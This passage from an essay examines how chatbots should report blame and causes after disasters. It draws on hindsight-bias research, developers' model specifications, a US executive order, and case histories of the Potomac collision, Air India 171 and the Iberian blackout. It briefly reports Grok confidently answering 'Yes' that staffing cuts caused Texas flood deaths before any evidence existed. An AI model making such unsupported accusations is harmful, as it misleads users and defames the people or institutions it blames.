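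In a second experiment, 80 students heard the outcome and tried to answer as if they hadn't. The average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed what others who didn't know the outcome had said, and the average effect was 8.7 points. The third experiment is closest to what people do when they say an official "should have known".

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students told that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among students told that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, an engineer's memo about a crack looks decisive once the dam has burst, even if it was one of hundreds of memos in the file.

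FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work and one success, which had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39. The bias is probably real but moderate. A shift of ten points could make a close decision look negligent, but it couldn't make an unforeseeable flood look obvious.

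AI models may be less prone to hindsight bias than people are. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 90 everyday situations and asked how likely an outcome was. In a separate session, Jhang told the models that the outcome had happened and asked them to set that aside and estimate its likelihood again from the situation alone. Their second estimates were slightly lower on average, the opposite of hindsight bias. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude's estimates were about 4 points higher. The situations are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Jhang also cites a clinical study that found a shift resembling hindsight bias.

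A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up hindsight bias from what it reads. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for spotting news passages that could bias readers, lists signs of this bias, including "they should have known" and quoting early warnings while leaving out how uncertain things were. A chatbot looking for warnings should therefore look for false alarms too. If a mayor received 40 flood warnings in ten years and 39 came to nothing, those false alarms matter a good deal in judging whether ignoring the last warning was reckless.

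### Errors as symptoms

Many safety researchers would object to naming people at all. The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. The last mistake, made by a pilot or nurse, is only one hole. Others are what he called latent conditions, such as poor design, thin staffing or bad training, which managers and designers may have created years before. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, argues that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in a system, so investigators should explain it. People usually did what made sense to them at the time. If a hospital fires a nurse who misread a confusing label but keeps the label, another nurse could make the same mistake.

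Fischhoff came to a similar view from his experiments. He thought it unfair to harshly criticize people who made mistakes in a fallible system unless somebody also admitted that the system was fallible and improved it.

This is a strong argument against naming the dispatcher who missed a call, but a much weaker one against naming the executive who halved the number of dispatchers. Latent conditions are often decisions that a particular person signed on a particular date. A report that finds "systemic failures" without saying who approved the system can leave the same people in charge of it, as can a report that blames a "cloudburst". This wording helps senior decision-makers most, because their mistakes usually harm people through a system.

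Defenders of the system view can reply that executives work in systems too. The executive had a budget from the legislature, and the legislators had voters who disliked taxes. If pressure from above excuses the dispatcher, it seems to excuse everyone. But the excuse gets weaker as people gain power to change their circumstances. A dispatcher can't hire a second dispatcher, but an executive usually has some choice about what to cut. Tracing causes upward also has a limit, because almost any budget decision is somewhere in the history of a flood. Reason later warned that investigators might be looking too far from the accident.

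### What evidence would justify a name

A chatbot can report a decision without claiming that it caused anything. If council minutes show that a town rejected a levee in 2019, the chatbot can say so on the first day of a flood, and people may need to know. But listing the decision straight after the death toll implies that it caused the deaths. The chatbot should also say whether anyone has shown that the levee would have held back this flood, and it shouldn't list only one political party's decisions.

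Claiming more takes more evidence, and the kind depends on who or what the chatbot names:

| Named | Evidence that it contributed | Further evidence for blame |
|---|---|---|
| An institution | It controlled the decision, and a reconstruction shows that another choice would probably have reduced the harm | It had a duty to act and knew of the danger beforehand |
| A policy | Results from similar places with and without it, and signs that it made a difference in this case | What the people who adopted it knew about the risk |
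| A private individual | Findings by investigators who examined the records and heard the person's account | A similarly trained person in the same position would probably have acted differently |

The best protection against hindsight bias is a document written before the disaster. A law already in force, an engineer's report or a rejected funding request shows what people knew or were required to do at the time, as the Texas rule on camp evacuation plans did. But the rule doesn't show that compliance would have saved anyone.

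A policy affects many places at once, so finding out whether it contributed to a disaster requires comparing places with and without it. If towns that relaxed their building codes lost more roofs than similar towns that didn't, in the same winds, relaxing the codes probably contributed to the damage overall. To say that it caused the loss of a particular house, someone has to check whether the builder of that house used the looser rules.

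The test for blaming an individual, close to one that Reason recommended, is whether a colleague with the same training would have made the same mistake. If so, the problem probably lies in the job. Ministers and mayors are more like institutions, since their official decisions are public and explaining them is part of their work. A private individual has no such public role and may have no way to respond, and naming one also risks defamation. Before an investigation has reported, a chatbot can nearly always write "the dispatcher on duty". The dispatcher's name would not help the public understand why the warning failed.

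## The case for reporting the dispute without taking a side

A chatbot that names the decisions behind a disaster has to judge which ones mattered and which were wrong, and Democrats and Republicans often disagree about that. It could instead leave the judgment to the user by reporting who blames what, what evidence they cite and what stake they have in the answer, without asserting a cause itself.

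Party loyalty affects whom people blame even when they have the same facts. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage. People who were shown the officials' parties put more blame on officials from the opposing party, while people who were told each official's job made more principled judgments. A chatbot can explain officials' responsibilities, such as who was supposed to send the warning, without deciding who failed.

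A chatbot also reaches far more people than a columnist does. When a columnist gets a cause wrong, other columnists usually object, and readers may see their objections. A chatbot gives much the same answer to everyone who asks. Grok and ChatGPT contradicted each other about the Texas flood, but someone who asked only one of them would not have seen the disagreement.

The companies that make AI systems can also have a stake in the answer. Grok, for example, was answering questions about cuts that Musk's own initiative had pushed for. A "no" would have looked self-serving, and some people could have taken its "Yes" as a show of independence. Users have less reason to suspect either motive when a reply consists of other people's claims and evidence that users can check.

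Knowing who made a claim also helps people weigh it. A statement from the forecasters' union that it sees no problems from the Texas vacancies counts for more than the same statement from the White House, but an AI that answers only "no" leaves out who said it. OpenAI similarly committed itself to people's freedom to explore and debate ideas with AI in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

Finally, an accurate report of a dispute doesn't go out of date the way a verdict can. On July 6, 2025, a chatbot could have said that Democrats were linking the staffing cuts to the deaths and that nobody had yet shown a connection. Nothing in the later inquiries contradicts that statement.

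### What developers tell their models

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, models should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, although they should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

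When a topic has several sides, that version calls for giving them attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", rather than equal time. But after a disaster, half the country may believe an accusation that nobody has tested, and the rule doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more.

Under these rules, OpenAI also treated refusing to discuss a polarizing event as a kind of agenda, because silence favors whatever account is already dominant. A chatbot that declined to talk about the Texas flood out of respect for the victims would have broken the rules.

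The same version ranks five possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five results score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A model should then answer confidently whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and it should never hedge. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead, the model should hedge when its chance of being right is between 50% and about 83%, and answer confidently only above that. These scores are invented, but both sets fit OpenAI's ranking.

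A lot depends on how much harm a confident error would do, and to whom. The Spec's rule of thumb tells models to consider how relying on a wrong answer would affect the user. After a disaster, a wrong answer may most hurt someone the user has never met. But the Spec also asks for extra caution whenever errors could have serious real-world consequences, which would cover a false accusation.

OpenAI's guidance comes closest to breaking news in an example where a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good reply passes on what reports suggest, adds other possible reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks it as wrong to state a motive as fact or to dismiss the question as speculation. This is a sensible model for the first day of a disaster, although a company can confirm its own motive, while no one can settle the cause of a flood by announcing it.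 A wrong guess about a disaster is also more likely to accuse someone of killing people.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The post on X about Texas contained one, since it assumed that Trump had "gutted" the weather service. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on October 29, 2026, built around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which is close to the argument for letting users weigh the evidence.

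In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That complaint applies to questions about a disaster that is still unfolding, because those are hard cases.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies more on Claude's judgment than on rules. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026) concedes that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make the most sense when errors would be very damaging. But it warns that rules often don't account for the situation at hand. It asks Claude for real help, not "hedge-everything" answers, and treats excessive caution as a real drawback. On contested political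 topics, it asks Claude to give balanced information and generally keep its own opinions to itself, but not to pretend that the evidence is balanced when it isn't. It mostly leaves Claude to work out how this applies to an unfinished investigation.

xAI did address current events directly. The instructions it published for Grok in early July 2025 told the chatbot to find sources representing all parties when a question called for analysis of current events, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The first half is very close to the position in this section. Around the same time, Grok was answering "Yes" about Texas.

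A published rule is weak evidence of what a chatbot will do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those averages cover everything from tone to safety, so a model could score well overall and still handle disasters badly.

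Companies that build apps on an AI model can also turn off its neutrality. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user or app developer can override with explicit instructions. It promises never to use its own behind-the-scenes instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. But a partisan news site that builds an app on the same model makes no such promise, and its readers may not know what it told the model to do.

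### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, less than three weeks after the Texas flood, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to federal agencies' purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a memo of December 11, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry out the order.

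The order's "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", as it is in the first days after almost any disaster. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Neither of the order's two principles requires a model to give both sides equal space or to withhold a well-supported causal claim.

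The memo works through contracts. Vendors must supply a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report replies that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, including the instructions that govern replies when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Those instructions are probably the most useful to read for a disaster, but the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

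The Office of Management and Budget says in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The same should be true of a tool that summarizes flood reports for emergency managers, who need to know which levee failed more than they need both political parties' views on it.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. That May, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote in an acquisition letter that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It doesn't regulate the chatbots the public uses.

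The order could still influence the models the public uses, because companies often sell versions of the same model to the government and the public. It lets the government judge whether a model is neutral, even on questions about the government's own conduct. A company with federal contracts therefore has some reason to favor the administration when people ask whether its staffing cuts led to deaths. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to publish the rules for such answers so that both political parties can read them.

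### When balance misleads

Reporting both sides works badly when nearly all the evidence is on one side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. In about half the articles they sampled, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although scientists were never so evenly divided. Even if every quotation was accurate, readers could have come away with the wrong idea of what scientists thought.

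Giving the correct proportions may not be enough to stop readers from mistaking a lopsided dispute for an even one. The psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling apart the questions on which the experts largely agreed and those on which they were split, even though they had the same numbers. A chatbot reporting a lopsided dispute should therefore say plainly that most experts are on one side, and probably shouldn't give the minority view equal space.

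A chatbot also makes a judgment when it chooses whom to quote. After the Texas flood, quoting the Senate Democratic leader and the White House press secretary would have made the dispute about federal cuts, while quoting parents and the camp's owners would have made it about evacuation. Both versions could be accurate and even-handed, but readers would have looked for the cause in different places. Politicians also tend to speak first and most often, while the people who know the most may be in the hospital, grieving or told by a lawyer to say nothing. A chatbot that quotes whoever is talking will therefore usually describe a political dispute, even if the important decisions were made at the camp.

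OpenAI rightly counts selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering a user, but no reply can include everyone, so a chatbot needs a way to choose whom to include. It could reasonably start with people who have direct evidence or had a duty to act, and bring in politicians mainly when the user asks about the political argument. It should also mention any important possibility that nobody prominent is promoting.

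A list of claims can also spread an unfounded accusation. After the Texas flood, some people blamed a company that had seeded clouds in the state two days earlier, although meteorologists explained that cloud seeding can't produce a storm of that size. "Some blame cloud seeding, but experts disagree" is true, but it would have introduced the accusation to many people who had never heard it.

Attributing an accusation to its source doesn't remove the harm it does. In experiments published in 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues showed people headlines about political candidates. Asking in a headline whether a candidate had ties to something disreputable hurt people's impression of him almost as much as stating that he did. Chatbot replies differ from headlines and have room to explain the evidence. Even so, a chatbot has little reason to volunteer a baseless accusation,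 especially against a private person or a small company. If a user asks about one, the reply should open with the evidence against it.

### Being neutral about values but not about facts

Someone can be neutral about values without being neutral about facts. A chatbot used by millions has good reason not to decide for them whether a poor county should spend its money on sirens or on roads, because that depends partly on what people care about. But whether sirens would have woken people in a particular campground is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet.

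Developers and the government draw roughly this line. OpenAI's 2025 rules separate factual questions from moral ones, Anthropic's allow for balance without false balance, and the executive order has one principle for truth and another for ideology. But a factual question can quickly become a party issue. Whether the vacancies made the forecast worse is still a factual question after two senators have argued about it. If a chatbot treats a question as moral because it has become controversial, politicians can keep it from stating any fact by arguing about that fact.

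The line is clear enough for many questions, although naming an omission as a cause already implies that somebody should have acted. Suppose a user had asked whether climate change worsened the July 2026 heatwave in the eastern United States. This question is factual, so under the 2025 rules a model should emphasize the best-supported answer. It could say that warming made the humid heat worse, and that the evidence on daytime temperatures was weaker. Giving equal space to the scientists and to a think tank that rejects attribution would misrepresent the evidence. The answer shouldn't change if the user sounds skeptical, because OpenAI tells models not to vary the facts according to how someone phrases a question.

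A question of blame takes more work. Suppose a user had asked, on the first weekend after the Texas flood, whether Kerr County was to blame for the deaths because it had turned down a warning system. The question has several parts, and only one of them is about values:

| Part of the question | What a chatbot could have answered that weekend |
|---|---|
| Did the county turn the system down? | Yes, in 2017, because of the cost |
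| Would the system have saved lives? | Nobody knows yet. It depends on where the sirens would have stood, who would have heard them and whether people could have reached high ground |
| Did officials know about the danger? | They knew that the river flooded. The records from 2017 would show how serious they thought the risk was |
| Was it wrong to save the money? | People disagree about how much safety a county owes its residents, and these are the main arguments |

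Only the last part calls for reporting a dispute without taking a side. The second part calls for saying that nobody knows. "The county's critics say sirens would have saved lives, and its defenders say they wouldn't" suggests that each side has evidence, but neither had tested anything that weekend.

The person who posted on X about Texas demanded a yes or a no. In one of its 2025 examples, OpenAI approves of a model that responds to such pressure by jokingly pretending to flip a coin and announcing the result. That is harmless in a debate about pineapple on pizza, but after two dozen girls have died, a random "yes" is an accusation. The chatbot should decline to give a one-word answer and explain what nobody has established yet.

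## How early explanations of crashes and a blackout have held up

If investigations usually confirmed the first explanation of a disaster, a chatbot would have little reason to wait for them, but if they rarely did, even a hedged early estimate could mislead people. Dated records of early claims and later findings exist for three recent disasters: a midair collision over Washington, the crash of Air India Flight 171, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal. In all three, early claims about what happened have generally held up better than early claims about why it happened.

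### The Washington midair collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport and fell into the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

At a White House briefing the next day, President Trump suggested that diversity programs at the FAA, the aviation regulator, had lowered the standard for air traffic controllers. A reporter asked whether he was saying that diversity hiring had caused the crash, and he answered, "It just could have been." Asked how he could conclude that, he cited common sense. He said only that this was possible, and he also said that nobody yet knew the cause. But he signed a memorandum the same day ordering a review of the agency's hiring, and many people will have taken him to be blaming diversity hiring for the crash.

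His explanation could be right only if diversity programs had changed who got the job, this had put a less capable controller on duty, and a more capable one would probably have prevented the collision. By January 30, nobody had published evidence for any of this.

Two other early claims were better supported. News outlets, citing an internal FAA document, reported that one controller had been handling both helicopters and planes, normally a job for two people at that hour. On January 31, Trump wrote that the helicopter had been flying far above its limit of 200 feet. Investigators initially had conflicting figures: the tower's display had shown the helicopter at 200 feet, but the collision happened at about 325 feet according to the jet's recorder. By February 14 they had data from the helicopter's recorder, which showed it at 278 feet. Trump was right that the helicopter was too high, though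 whether it was "far" too high is debatable.

That left open why the helicopter was too high, and whether it would have been safe at the correct height. Investigators partly answered the second question on March 11, only six weeks after the collision, when they issued urgent recommendations to close part of the helicopter route whenever planes were using one runway. They had calculated that a helicopter at its permitted height could pass as little as 75 feet below a plane landing there.

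The NTSB voted on the probable cause on January 27, 2026, two days short of a year after the collision. The full statement, in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. It then cites the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly or act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

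The board also named other causes. The helicopter crew didn't keep clear of the jet. The tower team lost track of the situation because of the workload from combining the helicopter and plane positions, and it had no process for assessing risk as it developed. The Army hadn't made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, so the crew flew too high. The board listed five contributing factors, including airline schedules that regularly strained the tower.

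Hiring isn't on the list, and none of the board's 33 new recommendations to the FAA would change who can become a controller. That falls short of a finding that hiring made no difference, but the board attributed the controllers' mistakes to their workload and the missing risk process. The early report that one controller was doing two jobs therefore held up, though this was one cause among several.

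In the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), chairwoman Jennifer Homendy says the conditions for the collision "were in place long before the night of Jan. 29." The FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport, and its local controllers had raised concerns. This supports the case for naming decisions, since the most important ones were years old and on record, but the people who blamed a decision on the first day picked the wrong one.

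Some of the board's conclusions would have been very hard to reach early. Investigators found that equipment able to receive other aircraft's broadcast positions could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. To calculate this, they needed both flight paths and a reconstruction of what the equipment would have displayed, and a chatbot had nothing like that in February 2025. By mid-March, though, it could have told people that investigators considered the route dangerous enough to close part of it, without calling the route the cause.

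### Air India 171

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed into the buildings of a medical college 35 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground.

In the first days, commentators suggested birds in the engines, wrongly set flaps or contaminated fuel. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) found no support for any of these in its preliminary report of July 12. Airport video showed no significant bird activity, the flap lever was in a normal takeoff position, and samples of the fuel supply passed tests.

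The same report revealed that seconds after takeoff, the two switches that control the fuel supply to the engines went from "run" to "cutoff," about one second apart. Nobody outside the investigation seems to have known this for certain before. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The bureau did not identify which pilot said what. The switches went back to "run" about ten seconds later and the engines began to restart, but the plane was too low to recover.

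This explained why the plane lost power, but not why the switches changed. A pilot could have moved them on purpose, or by mistake, as investigators concluded had happened with the propeller levers in the 2023 crash in Nepal. A mechanical fault could have let them slip. An electrical fault could have cut off the fuel or changed the recorded signal without anyone touching the switches. The bureau wrote that the switches had "transitioned," which fits all of these explanations. Many news stories changed this to "moved," which suggests that a person moved them.

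Within a week, American newspapers reported that US officials' early assessment pointed to one of the pilots. Some commentators went further and called the crash deliberate. Homendy, whose agency was assisting the Indian investigators, called such reports premature and speculative.

Others looked for a fault in the aircraft. The fuel switches have a lock, so a pilot has to lift each one before moving it. In 2018 the FAA warned that the lock might be disengaged on some Boeing switches, but Air India had not carried out the optional inspections. A US group called the Foundation for Aviation Safety pointed to the aircraft's history of electrical problems. It has also accused the investigating bureau of "systemic obfuscation," according to The New Indian Express' *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (2026).

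The theory about the lock became less likely in July 2026, when a minister told India's parliament that investigators had so far found no defects in the locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). However, IANS' *Air India Crash* (2026) adds that the complete thrust control module, which contains the switches, was still under examination at the manufacturer's facility in Seattle. Its headline nevertheless called the switch "cleared." *Indien* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de, has a headline that translates as "No malfunction of the fuel switches," although its opening paragraph says only that India was moving somewhat away from one theory. A chatbot that relied on these headlines would have left out both the words "so far" and the unfinished examination.

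If the lock on the switches worked perfectly, the switches would be less likely to have slipped. That would raise the chance of every other explanation, including an honest mistake and an electrical fault, so it wouldn't show that a pilot meant to crash the plane.

A court filing that month could be misread in a similar way. It mentioned a review of the cockpit recorder and a "psychological autopsy," a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026), noted that the filing did not identify the person or disclose any findings. Investigators routinely look into a crew's health and circumstances, and after the cockpit exchange they would have had to consider the crew's state of mind whatever they suspected. So the fact that they did the review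 is very weak evidence about what they found.

The final report on the Air India crash has been delayed repeatedly. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) attributed part of the delay to work on the engines by their manufacturer, GE Aerospace. On July 28, the government told India's Supreme Court to expect the report by mid-September, or by the end of October at the latest. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that investigators had run four simulations by then, and that the court wanted a pilots' federation to be able to submit material, including a US firm's findings. On November 18, the solicitor general said the investigation was in its final stage and asked for another two to three weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026).

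The bureau had not published its findings by late November 2026, more than 17 months after the crash. No official body has found either pilot responsible, so a chatbot should not say that one of them was.

The report may not end the argument when it comes out. One pilot's father and a safety organization are asking the court for an independent inquiry. Mehta reports in *Air India AI 171 Crash* that the organization's lawyer has alleged a conflict of interest, because three of the five investigators came from India's aviation regulator, whose own oversight could be at issue. The court decided in July to wait for the bureau's report before ruling.

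In July 2025, the public evidence fit an accident or a fault as well as it fit a pilot crashing the plane on purpose. Blaming a pilot was therefore not a good answer at the time, and although it could still turn out to be right, that wouldn't improve the reasoning behind it. From the day of the preliminary report, a chatbot could have usefully said that the engines lost power because their fuel was cut off, and that nobody had established why.

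### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power went out across mainland Spain and Portugal. Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* (2025) documents false explanations that started almost at once. At 12:56, someone posted text from a supposed CNN article in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, blamed a Russian cyberattack. She had not said this, and CNN had not published the article.

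A claim about the weather looked much more credible. At 4:03 p.m., Sky News reported that the Portuguese grid operator, REN, had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" in Spain. The BBC reported the same at 4:07 and CNN Portugal at 4:08. The Guardian also carried a related version, which described an "induced atmospheric vibration" in high-voltage lines. REN denied making either statement, and Spain's weather agency had recorded nothing unusual before the blackout.

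CNN Portugal had relied on a Reuters alert that Reuters later withdrew, and the other outlets may well have used the same one. A chatbot searching the web that afternoon would have found several reputable outlets in agreement and could easily have mistaken a single error for several confirmations. Corrections didn't fully solve the problem, because the BBC and Sky News had not corrected their articles by May 7.

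An explanation that officials are investigating is different from one they have confirmed. Jones (2025) reports in *Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online* that Spanish authorities investigated whether a cyberattack had caused the blackout. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, dismissed the idea the next day, but the prime minister did not rule it out and a court began its own inquiry. A chatbot could have reported all of this accurately without suggesting that a cyberattack was likely.

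The argument about renewable energy lasted longer because it involved a real feature of the grid. Solar power was supplying around 60% of Spain's electricity when the blackout began. Fritz Vahrenholt, a German chemist and critic of his country's energy policy, called surplus solar power the "primary cause." DW's *Fact check* (2025), published four days after the blackout, rated the theory "unproven." That rating was right, but one of the arguments for it was weak. *Fact check* pointed out that regulations require solar plants to reduce their output gradually, instead of switching off abruptly, when the grid's frequency gets too high. Regulations don't show how equipment actually behaves, and investigators later found that many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs. The main problem also turned out to be voltage, not frequency.

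ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel included staff from the Spanish and Portuguese operators, but its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout hadn't affected. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel published a factual report on October 3, 2025, and a final report on the causes on March 20, 2026.

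To follow the panel's explanation, it helps to know about reactive power, which flows back and forth on an alternating-current grid without delivering any net energy to customers. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, shows how the grid lost control of its voltage:

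- **In the half hour before the blackout:** power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators successfully damped these oscillations, but their measures reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage.
- **By 12:32:** only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had disconnected some while the voltage was low, and switching them back by hand took too long.
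- **At the same time:** many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose. Some conventional plants didn't absorb as much as the rules called for.
- **From 12:32:57 to 12:33:17:** three major losses of generation, of 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, hit southern and western Spain. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further and caused others to disconnect.
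- **At 12:33:21:** the lines to France and Morocco disconnected. The grid's automatic defenses had cut off some customers to save the rest, but this couldn't stop a failure that came from too much voltage.

Spain also let its main lines run at up to 435 kilovolts (the limit in Portugal was 420), which left little room before plants began to disconnect. The panel concluded that there was no single cause, and it did not assign responsibility to anyone.

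Red Eléctrica's account from the day after now looks partly right. It described two sudden losses of generation in the southwest, a second and a half apart. The panel found three losses over 20 seconds, caused by a voltage problem. Portugal's prime minister said correctly on the first day that the trouble began in Spain.

People still disagree about what the panel's findings mean for renewable energy. In October 2025, The Sun Malaysia reported that ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, had said Spain's growing reliance on renewables played no role. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* summarized the final report as showing that renewables did play a role. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about how much renewable power Spain used and the second is about how renewable plants behaved. Those plants' fixed settings helped the voltage get out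 of control, so "no role" is too strong unless it refers only to the amount of renewable power. But the findings don't support blaming "too much solar" either, because the settings were a choice and conventional plants also failed to control the voltage.

The panel also tested a popular argument against renewables, that the blackout happened because the grid had too little inertia. The spinning turbines in conventional power stations have inertia that slows changes in frequency, while most solar plants have none. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the panel found that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's grid with "significantly higher inertia values." Early commentators needed this kind of counterfactual but didn't have it. Many of them explained the blackout as a familiar kind of grid failure, but ENTSO-E describes it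 as the first European blackout of its kind.

Some of the causes of the blackout may never be known. The expert panel couldn't identify why some generators disconnected beforehand, because their owners had no fault records, according to the final report as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The day after the blackout, Vox, a far-right Spanish party, said that the government and the grid operator knew "perfectly well" what had happened and were hiding it. That looks doubtful, since the experts took almost 11 months and still couldn't explain everything.

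### Early claims and later findings

The table gives the main early claims, with the time from the disaster to the finding.

| Early claim | About what or why | First appeared | Later finding | Time to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The helicopter was above its height limit | What | 2 days | Confirmed | 16 days |
| Diversity hiring led to the Washington collision | Why | 1 day | Not among the causes or contributing factors; the helicopter route came first | 12 months |
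| One controller was doing two jobs, which made the collision more likely | Why | 1 day | The workload was one of several causes | 12 months |
| Birds, flaps or bad fuel brought down Air India 171 | Why | Days | No supporting evidence in the preliminary report | 1 month |
| A faulty lock let the fuel switches slip | Why | 1 month | No defect found in the lock so far | 13 months |
| A pilot deliberately cut off the fuel | Why | About 1 month | No official finding | Open after 17 months |
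| The Iberian blackout began in Spain | What | Same day | Confirmed | 5 months |
| A cyberattack caused the blackout | Why | 23 minutes | No sign of one | 5 months |
| Rare weather caused the blackout | Why | 3½ hours | REN denied saying so; not among the panel's causes | 1 day for the denial, 11 months for the causes |
| Too much solar power caused the blackout | Why | 2 days | Poor voltage control, partly because of how wind and solar plants were set up | 11 months |

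Claims about why a disaster happened mostly took longer to settle, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. But a chatbot can sometimes reject a bad one without waiting months, because checking where a claim came from is often much faster than checking whether it is true. The weather explanation for the blackout, for example, relied on a statement attributed to REN, and REN was able to deny issuing it within a day.

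Claims that named a single cause also held up worse than claims that something contributed. The NTSB and the European panel both listed many factors, and almost no claim about "the" cause is consistent with such a finding. The report about the overworked controller held up because overwork only had to be part of the explanation.

These cases can't show how often early explanations are wrong. The disasters are famous partly because people argued about them, and journalists publish fact-checks of false claims much more often than of true ones. Early explanations can also be right, as when Canada's prime minister said that a missile had hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. Even if someone had picked three disasters at random and the first explanation had failed in all three, first explanations could still be right as much as 63% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. To measure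 the error rate, researchers would have to choose the disasters before anyone knew how the inquiries would end and record every causal claim from the first days, including the dull ones that turned out to be correct. They would also need a rule for scoring claims that are partly right, like the one about solar power.

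## Whether AI systems can tell an established cause from a guess

On the afternoon of the Iberian blackout, a chatbot with flawless web search would have found several respected news outlets reporting that rare weather had caused it. Finding a reported cause is a different skill from judging how well the evidence supports it. Audits of chatbots on the news mostly measure whether they can find what was reported, and chatbots have become good at that. There is much less evidence on how well they judge the support for a reported cause.

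### Finding what reporters have written

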